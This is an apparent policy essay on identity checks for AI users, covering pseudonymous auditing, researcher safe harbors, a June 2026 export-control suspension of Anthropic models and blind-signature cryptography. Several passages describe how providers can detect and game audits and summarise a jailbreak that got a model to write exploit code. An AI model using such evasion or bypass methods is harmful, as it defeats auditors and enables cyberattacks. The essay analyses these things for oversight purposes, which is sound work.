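Some research on AI models works only if the provider doesn't recognize the researcher. An ID check makes this research harder, and a rule of one account per person can make parts of it impossible.

### Who needs another name

An auditor has to look like an ordinary customer to learn what ordinary customers receive. Artificial Analysis, which measures the performance of AI endpoints, runs some of its tests with keys that providers supply for benchmarking. According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, when the main tests don't use an anonymous account, the firm registers one separately to check that nobody is manipulating the results.

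Safety testers break a provider's rules on purpose, so they risk losing their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. The paper withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. In the case it described, an artist found that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted work, and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning. Each suspension cost the artist a subscription fee, and Midjourney also blocked the artist's credit cards and email addresses. A ban attached to a passport would be harder to get around, and the tester would also lose access to the model for all other work.

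Security researchers and journalists may also fear legal action. Midjourney once warned users in its terms of service that if their copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." When The New York Times sued OpenAI, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's tests of its models amounted to hacking. Former employees also worry about non-disparagement agreements. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, criticized Meta for enforcing one.

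Many people who do research under a pseudonym need to hide their name only from the public. A reporter who uses Claude to study an extremist group may not mind if Anthropic knows their name, as long as the group doesn't. A reporter investigating Anthropic has more reason to mind, because their prompts may reveal the story to the company before it is published. Anthropic may never look at the prompts, but the reporter has no way to check.

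### When the provider recognizes the tester

A company that knows who is testing it can improve only what the tester sees. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Reuters uncovered in 2025. Japanese regulators were looking for scam advertisements in Meta's public ad library. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they searched for, ran the same searches, and deleted the ads that came up. The regulators saw fewer scams, and Meta avoided the cost of checking its advertisers systematically.

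Very little tampering is needed to change the result of an audit. Suppose a lender uses a model to approve loans, and an auditor submits 400 applications, 200 from men and 200 from women. The lender fails if the two approval rates differ by more than a set limit. Changing one answer moves one group's rate by half a percentage point, so a lender that is one point over the limit can pass by changing two answers. Godinot and colleagues give the general rule that the minimum number of changes is the excess gap multiplied by the size of the smaller group, here 0.01 × 200 = 2.

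The auditor can set a trap by including some applications whose real answers they already know, perhaps because they submitted them earlier through an ordinary account. If the lender changes one of those answers, the auditor will notice. The chance of catching the lender is 1 − (1 − *qm/n*)^*k*, where the lender changes *m* of *n* answers, the auditor includes *k* traps, and *q* is the probability that the lender can't tell a trap from any other application. With two changed answers out of 400:

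- 20 traps that the lender can't recognize catch it about 10% of the time.
- 100 such traps catch it about 39% of the time.
- 20 traps that the lender has an even chance of recognizing catch it about 5% of the time.
- Traps that the lender always recognizes never catch it.

Identity verification can reduce *q*. If the auditor opened the ordinary account with the same passport, the lender can look up which applications the auditor has already submitted and answer those honestly.

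Godinot and colleagues propose a way for a regulator to audit a company openly without revealing which questions it is checking. The company answers a much larger set of questions than the regulator needs. The regulator then reads only the answers it wants, using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method of fetching items from a database without revealing which ones. A dishonest company has to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing, which makes it easier to catch. But the auditor must be able to force the company to take part, which a journalist or a graduate student can't do.

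A pseudonym isn't enough to protect an audit if the provider can learn the test. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proves that a platform can always appear both fair and honest if it knows in advance what the auditor expects from an honest model. A tester who uses the same account every month gives the provider a chance to collect the questions, even if the account is under a pseudonym.

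An auditor testing a chatbot also has to allow for answers that vary by chance. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 requests for harmful content from a declared research account and another 1,000 from an ordinary one. The model complies with 12% of the first set and 18% of the second. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is about 1.6 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the six-point gap. With only 100 requests from each account, the standard error would be about five points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

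A provider can also treat testers differently without intending to. OpenAI explains on a help page for GPT-5.6 that it may temporarily run extra checks on every request from an account, including unrelated ones, if the account sends many cybersecurity or biology requests that OpenAI's systems flag as risky. A safety tester could easily trigger these checks and then measure how OpenAI treats a flagged account rather than an ordinary one. Spreading the requests over ten accounts would help, but it would look to the provider like a small distillation campaign.

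An unrecognized tester still sees only the model's answers. According to *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026), auditors who can only query a model won't detect that its developer edited the parameters by hand to pass a test, while auditors with the code and training data will. Some safety tests also require the provider's help. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarizes it, developers should give outside evaluators adequate access, which can include the model versions with the fewest safeguards. An anonymous customer can't get those versions. Privileged evaluators can therefore learn more about a model's capabilities, but pseudonymous ones are better placed to find out what the public receives.

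### Test accounts and the law

In the United States, the main legal worry for people who open fake accounts has been the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization". Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to test whether hiring websites discriminate by race or gender. They planned to create fictitious job seekers and jobs, then compare how the sites ranked the candidates. They would state in every profile that the person wasn't real. The plan still broke the sites' terms of service, which prohibited false information, so the researchers asked a court to protect them from prosecution.

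In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), Judge John Bates of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Wilson and Mislove's plan was not a crime under the CFAA. He reasoned that if breaking a consumer website's terms were criminal, each site could write its own criminal law in long documents that it could change at any time. Under his reading, a person would have to bypass an "authentication gate" to commit the crime, such as a password that shows the user is the person with access rights. Wilson and Mislove would not bypass one, because they would log in with passwords they had created for their own test accounts.

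Bates left open whether using false or borrowed business credentials would break the law, and identity checks bring AI research closer to that question. Wilson had once used borrowed business information to get past a check on CareerBuilder, another hiring site, but Bates didn't decide the issue because both researchers told the court they wouldn't use real-world business credentials in future. A tester who signs up for a chatbot under an invented name and a new email address is doing roughly what Bates allowed, but one who shows Persona a friend's passport may be bypassing an authentication gate, and may also be committing identity fraud.

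The ruling comes from a single trial court, and other courts don't have to follow it. The Supreme Court also read the CFAA narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but it left open whether a written policy alone can make access unauthorized. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this doesn't cover every kind of AI testing.

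None of this prevents a provider from closing an account or suing. Bates noted that breaking a site's terms could still have consequences in civil law. Longpre and colleagues warn that an AI company could sue under the CFAA or copyright law's ban on circumventing technical protections.

Providers expect some researchers to use more than one account. OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws, requires any victim account in a test attack to be a test account the researcher owns, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. But OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organization, so if a feature requires verification, a researcher may not be able to own both the attacking account and the victim account.

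ID checks would also interfere with an AI version of Wilson and Mislove's study. To learn whether a provider treats customers differently by name or nationality, an auditor would want accounts that differ only in that respect, but the auditor can't change the details on real passports. The auditor could instead recruit 100 real customers to send the same prompts from their own accounts. This would work well for harmless questions, but it would be hard to ask volunteers to risk a permanent ban by requesting something dangerous.

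### Safe harbors

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to commit to two safe harbors for good-faith researchers. The legal one would protect them from being sued. The technical one would protect their accounts, through either independent review of research proposals beforehand or a transparent appeal after a suspension. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone, and keep vulnerability details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

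More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea, according to Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) reported that still no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

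In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Policies generally accepted reports of familiar security problems, such as unauthorized access to data, but jailbreaks were in scope only 27% of the time. Yet most of the publicly reported AI incidents that the researchers compared with these policies concerned harmful content rather than technical flaws.

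HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, launched a standard safe harbor for AI research in January. Its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the safe harbor builds on the Justice Department's policy. A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts good-faith researchers from any terms of service that would interfere with their work and promises not to sue or report them, but it doesn't explicitly promise to leave their accounts open. An automated system may ban an account before anyone at the company learns that the user was doing research, so a researcher who is protected from legal action could still lose access.

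OpenAI and Anthropic have made some progress. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) began paying for reports of safety problems, such as hidden text that hijacks someone's AI agent, as well as security flaws. The program excludes jailbreaks except in occasional private campaigns that researchers can apply to join. In the May 2026 version of its main bug bounty policy, Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks, though it invites people to report them by email. It promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow the policy, but keeps "final and sole discretion" over whether someone is acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues had called that kind of clause the most important thing to change.

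Anthropic's policy also shows how a researcher can be both pseudonymous and recognizable. Participants must sign up with an email address from HackerOne and attach their HackerOne username to every request. The username can be a pseudonym, and Anthropic promises not to disclose a researcher's real name without consent unless the law requires it. This arrangement is sensible for finding bugs, which exist no matter who looks for them. It would be a poor way to measure how Claude treats the public, because the username marks every request as a test.

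Researchers who lose an account can appeal like anyone else. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans and overturned about 1,700, or roughly 3%. These figures cover all users, not just researchers, and the low success rate may mean that most of the bans were correct.

### The easiest excuse

Providers have good reason not to simply trust people who say they are researchers. As OpenAI acknowledged when it launched its trusted access program for cybersecurity, a defender and an attacker may send the same prompt. Providers argue that research is the most common cover for misuse. This is plausible, because a claim to be doing research can explain almost any dangerous prompt, is easy to make and is hard to disprove. However, there seems to be no published count of the excuses abusers give, so nobody outside the companies can tell how common this one is.

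The case for checking researchers doesn't depend on the ranking. Even if nearly everyone who claims to be a researcher today is honest, criminals would learn to make the same claim once it gave access to a more permissive model.

Longpre and colleagues answer that a safe harbor should depend on what people do rather than who they say they are. A company, or eventually a court, would later judge whether someone had reported the flaw, kept it confidential and avoided harming anyone, a test that a criminal would fail. This reply is convincing for research into bias, plagiarism or privacy, where a false claim does limited damage and the provider can close the account afterwards. It is much weaker for research into biological weapons, because the provider can't take back instructions that someone has already copied. A provider could reasonably allow pseudonyms for the first kind of research and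 require vetting for the second.

### Three ways to vet a researcher

The party that does the vetting doesn't have to be the provider.

| | Provider's researcher program | EU data access | Institutional vouching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the researcher | The provider | A national regulator | A university or nonprofit |
| Who is excluded | People without connections or a track record, and perhaps critics | People outside research organizations | People whom no accepted institution will sponsor |
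| Who can revoke access | The provider | The regulator | The institution, or the provider for the whole institution |
| What the provider learns | Name, affiliation and research plan | What data the study needs | The institution's name and a label for the researcher |
| What abuse it invites | Favoritism and control over publication | Selective or faulty data from the company, or misuse of personal data by a researcher | Careless or paid-for sponsorship, and pressure on the institution |

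Programs run by the provider can give the deepest access. Anthropic gave Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, the same access as an employee, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). But the provider knows who is testing its models and can choose people it expects to be friendly. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its programs. That evidence comes from informal conversations, so it can't show how often favoritism occurs.

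The provider can also control what researchers publish. For a program that paid people to find ways around its biology safeguards, OpenAI (2025) asked applicants for their name, affiliation and track record. Those it accepted had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering every prompt, answer and finding. Secrecy is easy to justify for a method of extracting biological weapons advice, but the agreement could also keep the public from learning that OpenAI had been slow to fix a problem.

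Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a national regulator, not the company, decides which researchers get access to a platform's data. The article applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated, so it covers a chatbot only if the Commission designates it. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to protect the data, and commit to publishing their results free of charge. They must also be studying systemic risks in the EU or the measures platforms take against them. If the regulator approves an application, it requires the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets, but it can't reject a researcher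 for being a critic.

This access is to records rather than to a test account, which can help with the measurement problem because old records may show what real users received before the company knew about the study. But the company still prepares the data. Godinot and colleagues list past cases in which platforms delayed access, failed to provide it, or shared data with errors that undermined published research. An AI provider's records would also include customers' conversations, so protecting a researcher's independence this way could reduce those customers' privacy.

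**An institution that vouches.** Longpre and colleagues propose that universities and nonprofits decide who may do research, using API keys that belong to the institution. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for outside researchers who wanted Meta's user data. Combined with the labels that intermediaries already use for their customers, the arrangement could work as follows:

1. A university checks a researcher's identity and proposal.
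2. It gives the researcher access through its own account, with a random label in place of a name, and keeps the table that connects the two.
3. The provider sees the university's name and the label.
4. If the provider finds misuse, it blocks that label and asks the university to investigate. A court could order the university to identify the person.

As on Ruiz's website, the labels let the provider block one person without cutting off the rest, while the university remains accountable. A cryptographic pseudonym could also limit what the university can link to the researcher.

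Vouching hides a researcher's name, but a key reserved for research still reveals that a test is under way. A large university could avoid this by sending its tests through the account its students and staff use every day, where a few thousand extra requests wouldn't stand out, but a small nonprofit doesn't have enough everyday traffic to hide its tests this way.

The scheme also depends on which institutions the provider accepts. Longpre and colleagues warn that companies could choose only a few partners or leave out those more critical of them. They suggest letting the National AI Research Resource, a US program that shares computing power and models with researchers, help choose partners, including nonprofits and universities abroad. Independent security researchers, whom the higher cybersecurity tiers already exclude, would still need an organization willing to take responsibility for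 them, and freelance journalists might have more trouble finding one. A university that doesn't want to lose free credits from the provider could refuse even a tenured professor.

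## What happens when users and rules cross borders?

A provider can know a customer's name without knowing which country's rules apply. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold two models from foreigners. Anthropic, which had begun asking selected customers for ID only two months earlier, withdrew both models from everyone.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of security partners on June 9. On June 12, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring it to obtain a license before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

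The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Fable identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass amounted to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and revealed only minor flaws. It later reported that every other model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code.

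| Date | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models | The public | Selected partners |
| June 12 | Lutnick's letter arrives | Nobody | Nobody |
| June 26 | A second letter exempts listed organizations | Nobody | A set of US organizations |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the controls | Nobody yet | The same organizations |
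| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable | The public | Selected partners |

Under the second letter, access depended on a person's employer. Organizations listed in an annex "and their foreign national employees" could receive Mythos without a license, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A Canadian at a listed bank could therefore use the model, while an American at an unlisted startup still had to wait for access.

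The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reported that, in return for the full lifting of the controls, Anthropic promised to look for and address security problems, tell the government about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. None of its published commitments involves checking a customer's nationality.

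### Why Anthropic shut out everyone

Anthropic gave little explanation at first. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on June 12, it wrote that it had to disable the models for all customers "to ensure compliance". It did not mention any difficulty in checking nationality.

Outsiders supplied that reason. Rozenshtein wrote three days later that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic announced that blocking only foreigners was not technically feasible on short notice, but the June 12 statement contains no such claim. Anthropic confirmed the explanation on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), writing that the order had taken effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality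 in real-time".

That is a narrower claim than saying nationality could not be checked at all. Given a few weeks, Anthropic could have asked Persona to check the passport of anyone who wanted to keep using Fable. Anthropic's existing ID check would have been of limited use, because it accepts driver's licenses and most customers had never gone through it.

The quoted wording was also broader than Anthropic's summary, which mentioned only foreign nationals. A license requirement for "any destination worldwide" would seem to cover an American on holiday in Paris. Without a license, Anthropic would have had to establish that a user was inside the United States and not a foreign person before continuing to serve them.

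Business customers would have made this harder still. Suppose a New York bank had built Fable into its internal software. The account and the server sending the requests are American, but the analyst who reads the answers is an Indian citizen on a work visa. No field in the request would show Anthropic the analyst's nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to work out which foreign employees and contractors could reach the models, even indirectly, and to look for software that automatically adopts a provider's latest model. Every customer with staff therefore has to apply the provider's nationality rule too.

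### Location, residence, nationality and ownership

Rules about borders can depend on a user's citizenship, permanent residence, current location, or employer's ownership, and each may involve a different country. Suppose Leyla, an Iranian citizen with a US green card, is in Toronto for three months, working for a Canadian company with a Chinese parent.

| Fact | Leyla's answer | Usual evidence | How the evidence can mislead |
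|---|---|---|---|
| Present location | Canada | IP address, phone location | A rented server or virtual private network can put her anywhere |
| Residence | United States | Residence permit, utility bill, tax record | It may be out of date after she moves |
| Nationality | Iranian | Passport, many national ID cards | It does not rule out a second nationality |
| Ownership of her employer | Chinese | Company registers, shareholder records | A shell company can hide the real owner |

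A rule based on location would let Leyla use Claude, but a rule based on her employer's ownership would not. The June order would have treated her differently from both. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign person" excludes U.S. citizens and lawful residents. Leyla was therefore not a foreign person, and checking only her passport would have misclassified her. But Anthropic would probably still have needed a license to serve her because she was in Canada.

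Most American driver's licenses don't prove citizenship, because states also issue them to residents who are not citizens. Only five states offer an "enhanced" license that does. In 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice and its research partners estimated that 21.3 million voting-age citizens did not have a passport, birth certificate or other proof of citizenship readily available. A strict check would lock many of them out of a model that the order allowed them to use.

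### When an answer counts as an export

The order reached people inside the United States through a legal idea called a deemed export, which occurs when someone "releases" technology or source code to a foreign person. If an American chip company shows a controlled design to a German engineer in Texas, export law can treat this as sending the design to Germany. The law goes by the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

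Whether a model releases anything when it answers a prompt is disputed. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that it generally doesn't, because the user never sees the model's source code or its weights, the numbers that make it work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, it also said that using software on someone else's server isn't an export. Companies have relied on those opinions for years.

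The government could answer that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by distillation, so access comes close to handing over the model. Harvard Law Review's essay compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The deemed-export rule exempts object code even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation arguably shouldn't make access to a model a controlled release. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because the distillation campaigns against Claude ran to many millions of exchanges and needed no rare skill.

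Rozenshtein describes a second theory, in which the model's answer is itself the export. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and working instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* agrees that some outputs can be controlled technology, case by case. This theory would justify controls on those answers but not on a poem. To justify blocking all foreign access, the government would have to show that Fable's safeguards were too weak to block the dangerous answers. The legal question therefore depends on the same dispute about how serious Amazon's bypass was.

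Lutnick also cited a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, as the basis for an order that applied worldwide, including to Canadians and Kenyans. Mayer Brown found a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence but no precedent for using that concern to justify a worldwide requirement. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never have to decide whether the rule could justify a worldwide order.

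The untested theory still puts pressure on providers. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for sharing new models with the government. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Even a provider that expects to win in court may prefer to cooperate, because its model could be offline until the case ends.

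Deemed-export rules are much easier to apply to a provider's own staff, some of whom handle the weights directly, than to its users. A provider can interview a few hundred people in sensitive jobs, but not millions of subscribers. Just Security's article cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It recommends vetting them by their access and conduct, such as continuing financial ties to a country of concern, rather than by nationality. Defense contractors have vetted staff this way for decades.

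### Providers' own country and ownership rules

Providers were excluding people by country long before Lutnick's letter. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of supported countries, and neither sells access in mainland China. These restrictions are mainly based on location, so a consultant from London may lose access when she travels to Shanghai, while a Chinese student in London can use the models.

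A rule based on location did little to stop a Chinese company from using Claude through a subsidiary in Singapore. In September 2025, Anthropic therefore barred organizations controlled from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. The ban includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions.

Ownership can be hard to assess. Suppose a Chinese company owns 70% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software developer in Dublin. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company 42% of the developer (0.7 × 0.6), which is under the limit. But the Chinese company controls the holding company, which controls the developer. Anthropic's rule also covers control, so the developer would probably be barred. Passport checks on the developer's staff, who may all be Irish, would not reveal the Chinese control.

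The rule doesn't bar a Chinese citizen who founds her own company in Dublin, because it depends on where a parent company has its headquarters, not where its shareholders were born. US chip controls use a similar test. Hogan Lovells explains that certain advanced chips require a license if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another listed country, wherever the buyer is.

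Copying by rival laboratories is the risk Anthropic has documented best, and for that risk, who owns a customer matters more than the customer's nationality. Ownership is also harder to establish, as MiniMax's shell company showed. A provider can ask a vetted organization for its shareholder records, but it can hardly do this for every small business that signs up with a credit card.

### People without an acceptable document

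The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people have no official proof of identity, down from its earlier estimate of 850 million. Most live in low-income and lower-middle-income countries. An AI provider's ID check would shut out fewer people than that today, because the figure includes many children and many adults who aren't online.

Document checks also exclude people whose documents the provider won't accept. OpenAI and Anthropic both reject digital IDs and temporary paper ones. A refugee whose passport expired during the journey may have only a paper certificate while waiting for an asylum decision. The certificate is official proof of identity, but it won't pass Persona's check. OpenAI accepts residence permits, so this person could pass once the permit arrived, perhaps a year or two later.

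Country rules can make verification harder for people who live abroad. When OpenAI introduced organization verification, it required an ID from a supported country, which made a rule about users' location work almost like a rule about their nationality. An Iranian engineer in Berlin, for example, was in a supported country, but her only passport was not from one. A German residence permit would solve this if OpenAI's system accepted it as ID.

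Losing even a little access could deprive these people of something valuable. Most customers can still use Claude's ordinary models without an ID, so the harm is currently limited to the features and tiers that require one. The harm would be much greater if a government required identification to use any capable model.

### US rules for cloud customers

Congress and the Commerce Department have focused mostly on the chips that train and run models, and on who rents them. In January 2024, the department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models. The companies would have had to question every customer to learn which ones were foreign. President Trump later revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting duty, and the proposal was still not final in mid-2025. In June 2026, lawmakers introduced a bill to let cloud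 companies report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Lawmakers would have had little reason to introduce the bill if the reporting duty had taken effect.

The department has since put identification duties into its rules for selling chips.

| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip licensing rule | Calls for buyers to screen remote users, and for a list of those in eight countries or with a parent company there | Published January 15, 2026 |
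| Remote access rule | Requires some overseas data centers to identify their end users | In force since November 16, 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items | Passed the House in January 2026; not passed by the Senate |
| Cloud Security Act | Would let cloud companies report suspected misuse | Introduced in June 2026 |

The Federal Register (2026) provides the details of the January rule. The November rule followed reports that Singapore-based Megaspeed had provided Chinese firms with computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reported that overseas data centers serving companies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran must now identify their end users. They must also investigate whether anyone in those countries directly or indirectly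 owns or controls a customer, according to the text quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). BIS issued the November rule as an interim final rule, without inviting comments first.

The Remote Access Security Act would settle part of the argument over Lutnick's letter. Crowell & Moring (2026) explains that BIS has not treated cloud computing services as exports, and that the bill would let the agency license remote access and punish violations. Whether the bill would cover access to a model depends on the final wording and on whether the model is a controlled item. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly even for its main purpose. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), industry groups and foreign governments object that the bill would give the US broad authority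 over a service that crosses borders. An earlier version stalled in the Senate, and the current one will lapse unless the Senate acts before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

These measures do little about distillation. A laboratory that copies Claude can train its own model on chips it already has, so it needs nothing from the United States except Claude's answers. A data center could identify every customer correctly and still miss a distillation campaign, because the requests go to Anthropic. The September joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI was a warning and did not require anyone to identify API customers. For now, the ownership rule, the occasional ID check and the bans are Anthropic's own, and it can enforce them only against accounts it has traced.

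### When one country wants ID data that another protects

A duty to identify users often requires personal data to cross a border, and the country it comes from may object. Suppose a data center in Malaysia rents American chips to a Chinese company and now has to identify the people who use them. Their names and ID numbers are in the company's staff records in Shanghai. China's Personal Information Protection Law sets conditions for sending such data abroad and forbids organizations to give personal data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. If the data center plans to pass the names to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Chinese company may be unable to provide them lawfully.

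The data center then has to turn the customer away or risk its supply of chips. US officials might be content with that result when the customer is Chinese, but the same conflict can arise with allies. The GDPR recognizes a foreign agency's order to hand over personal data only if the order is based on an international agreement, although a company may have other lawful grounds for the transfer. A European data center that sends its customers' identities to the US government might therefore have to justify the transfer to its own regulator.

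The United States has similar restrictions. The Department of Justice's *Provisions Pertaining to Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data* (2024) limits bulk transfers of Americans' data to countries of concern, including China and Russia, and to people and companies linked to them. For biometric identifiers such as face scans, "bulk" means data on more than 1,000 Americans. An AI provider that hired a Chinese-owned company to compare selfies with passports would soon pass that number and then have to meet federal security requirements or find another vendor. Encrypting the images or removing the names would not exempt the provider.

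The United States thus asks foreign companies for their customers' identities while restricting what identity data can leave the country. Either policy can be defended, but if other governments adopt both, a provider that operates in fifty countries could face demands for ID data and limits on exporting it in every one of them.

Checking documents locally would avoid some of these conflicts. A Brazilian company could examine a Brazilian customer's ID, keep the images in Brazil, and tell the provider only that the customer had passed. The provider would have to trust that company's check, much as it trusts a bank's single sign-on. This would satisfy a rule about who may use a model, but not a government that wants the names, because the provider wouldn't have them.

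### What a nationality rule achieves

Officials had a respectable case for acting quickly in June. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and Fable runs on the same underlying model. If officials believed that a bypass gave every Fable subscriber those abilities, it was prudent to stop access first and debate the evidence later. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls this argument persuasive.

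But the bypass is an argument for switching the model off for Americans as well as foreigners, because a criminal in Ohio could have used it too. Excluding just foreigners makes sense only if the main danger is a foreign government. Officials reportedly feared a China-linked group, but The Next Web treats those reports as unconfirmed. If Anthropic's tests were right, that group could have obtained the same results from a Chinese model.

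A foreign intelligence service is also the user best able to get around the rule. Suppose Fable had 100 million users abroad, of whom 1,000 worked for hostile governments. Barring everyone abroad would exclude about 100,000 lawful users for each hostile one. If half the hostile users then switched to stolen or borrowed American accounts, the rule would exclude about 200,000 lawful users for each hostile one it kept out. The ratio would be lower for a model that only a few thousand people abroad used, or if the provider could detect stolen accounts quickly.

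The cutoff harmed friendly countries as well as Anthropic. The State of AI reports that the models disappeared overnight from corporate systems in finance, healthcare and infrastructure. Before the G7 summit, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology, and European officials renewed their calls for "AI sovereignty". If a Toronto hospital switches to a Chinese open-weight model to avoid another sudden loss of access, neither Anthropic's safeguards nor US export controls will cover its use of that model.

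Lutnick's second letter was a better way to limit a dangerous model because it relied on organizations that officials had examined and let them take responsibility for their own staff. But the government still chose the organizations, and the first to regain access to Mythos were American. On June 30, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other Glasswing partners, some of them abroad. These partners had been using the model to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did.

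## Can a user prove eligibility without being identified?

A customer can prove to a provider that someone has checked her passport, or that she lives in a supported country, without giving her name. The mathematics behind this is more than forty years old, and ordinary phones already run parts of it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic accepts such a proof in place of an ID. One good reason to hesitate is that a provider needs to link a customer's requests to detect misuse that is visible only when they are read together.

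### Signing a message without reading it

In 1982 the cryptographer David Chaum described how a bank could sign a digital coin without seeing its serial number, so that the bank couldn't later trace who spent it. The method, called a blind signature, is like signing through an envelope lined with carbon paper. The bank signs the outside, the carbon paper copies the signature onto a slip inside, and only the customer opens the envelope.

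The digital version can use RSA, a common signature scheme with three numbers. Everyone knows the modulus *n* and the public exponent *e*, but only the signer knows the private exponent *d*. To sign a message, the signer raises it to the power *d*, divides by *n* and keeps only the remainder. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power *e* and again taking the remainder after dividing by *n*, which gives back the message.

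Suppose *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, and Ana Ruiz, the biologist, wants a signature on the number 5 without revealing it.

1. Ruiz picks a secret blinding factor, 2, and cubes it to get 8. She multiplies 8 by her message, 5, to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7. She sends the 7.
2. The signer raises 7 to the seventh power, which gives 823,543 and leaves 28. The signer returns the 28.
3. Ruiz divides 28 by her blinding factor and gets 14, which is her signature.
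4. Anyone can check it by cubing 14. The result is 2,744, which leaves 5, the original message.

Blinding works because the signer's exponent turns the 8 back into a 2, which Ruiz can then divide out. The signer has seen 7 and 28 but never 5 or 14. It can't work out the 5 from the 7, because a message of 10 with a blinding factor of 16 would also have produced a 7, and a faster computer wouldn't help it choose between the two. Anyone can factor 33 and calculate *d*, so real keys are hundreds of digits long.

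A signer who can't read the message can't give the signature a meaning specific to one person, so every signature made with the same key has to mean the same thing, such as "good for one request" or "this person passed an ID check".

### Tokens at an inference endpoint

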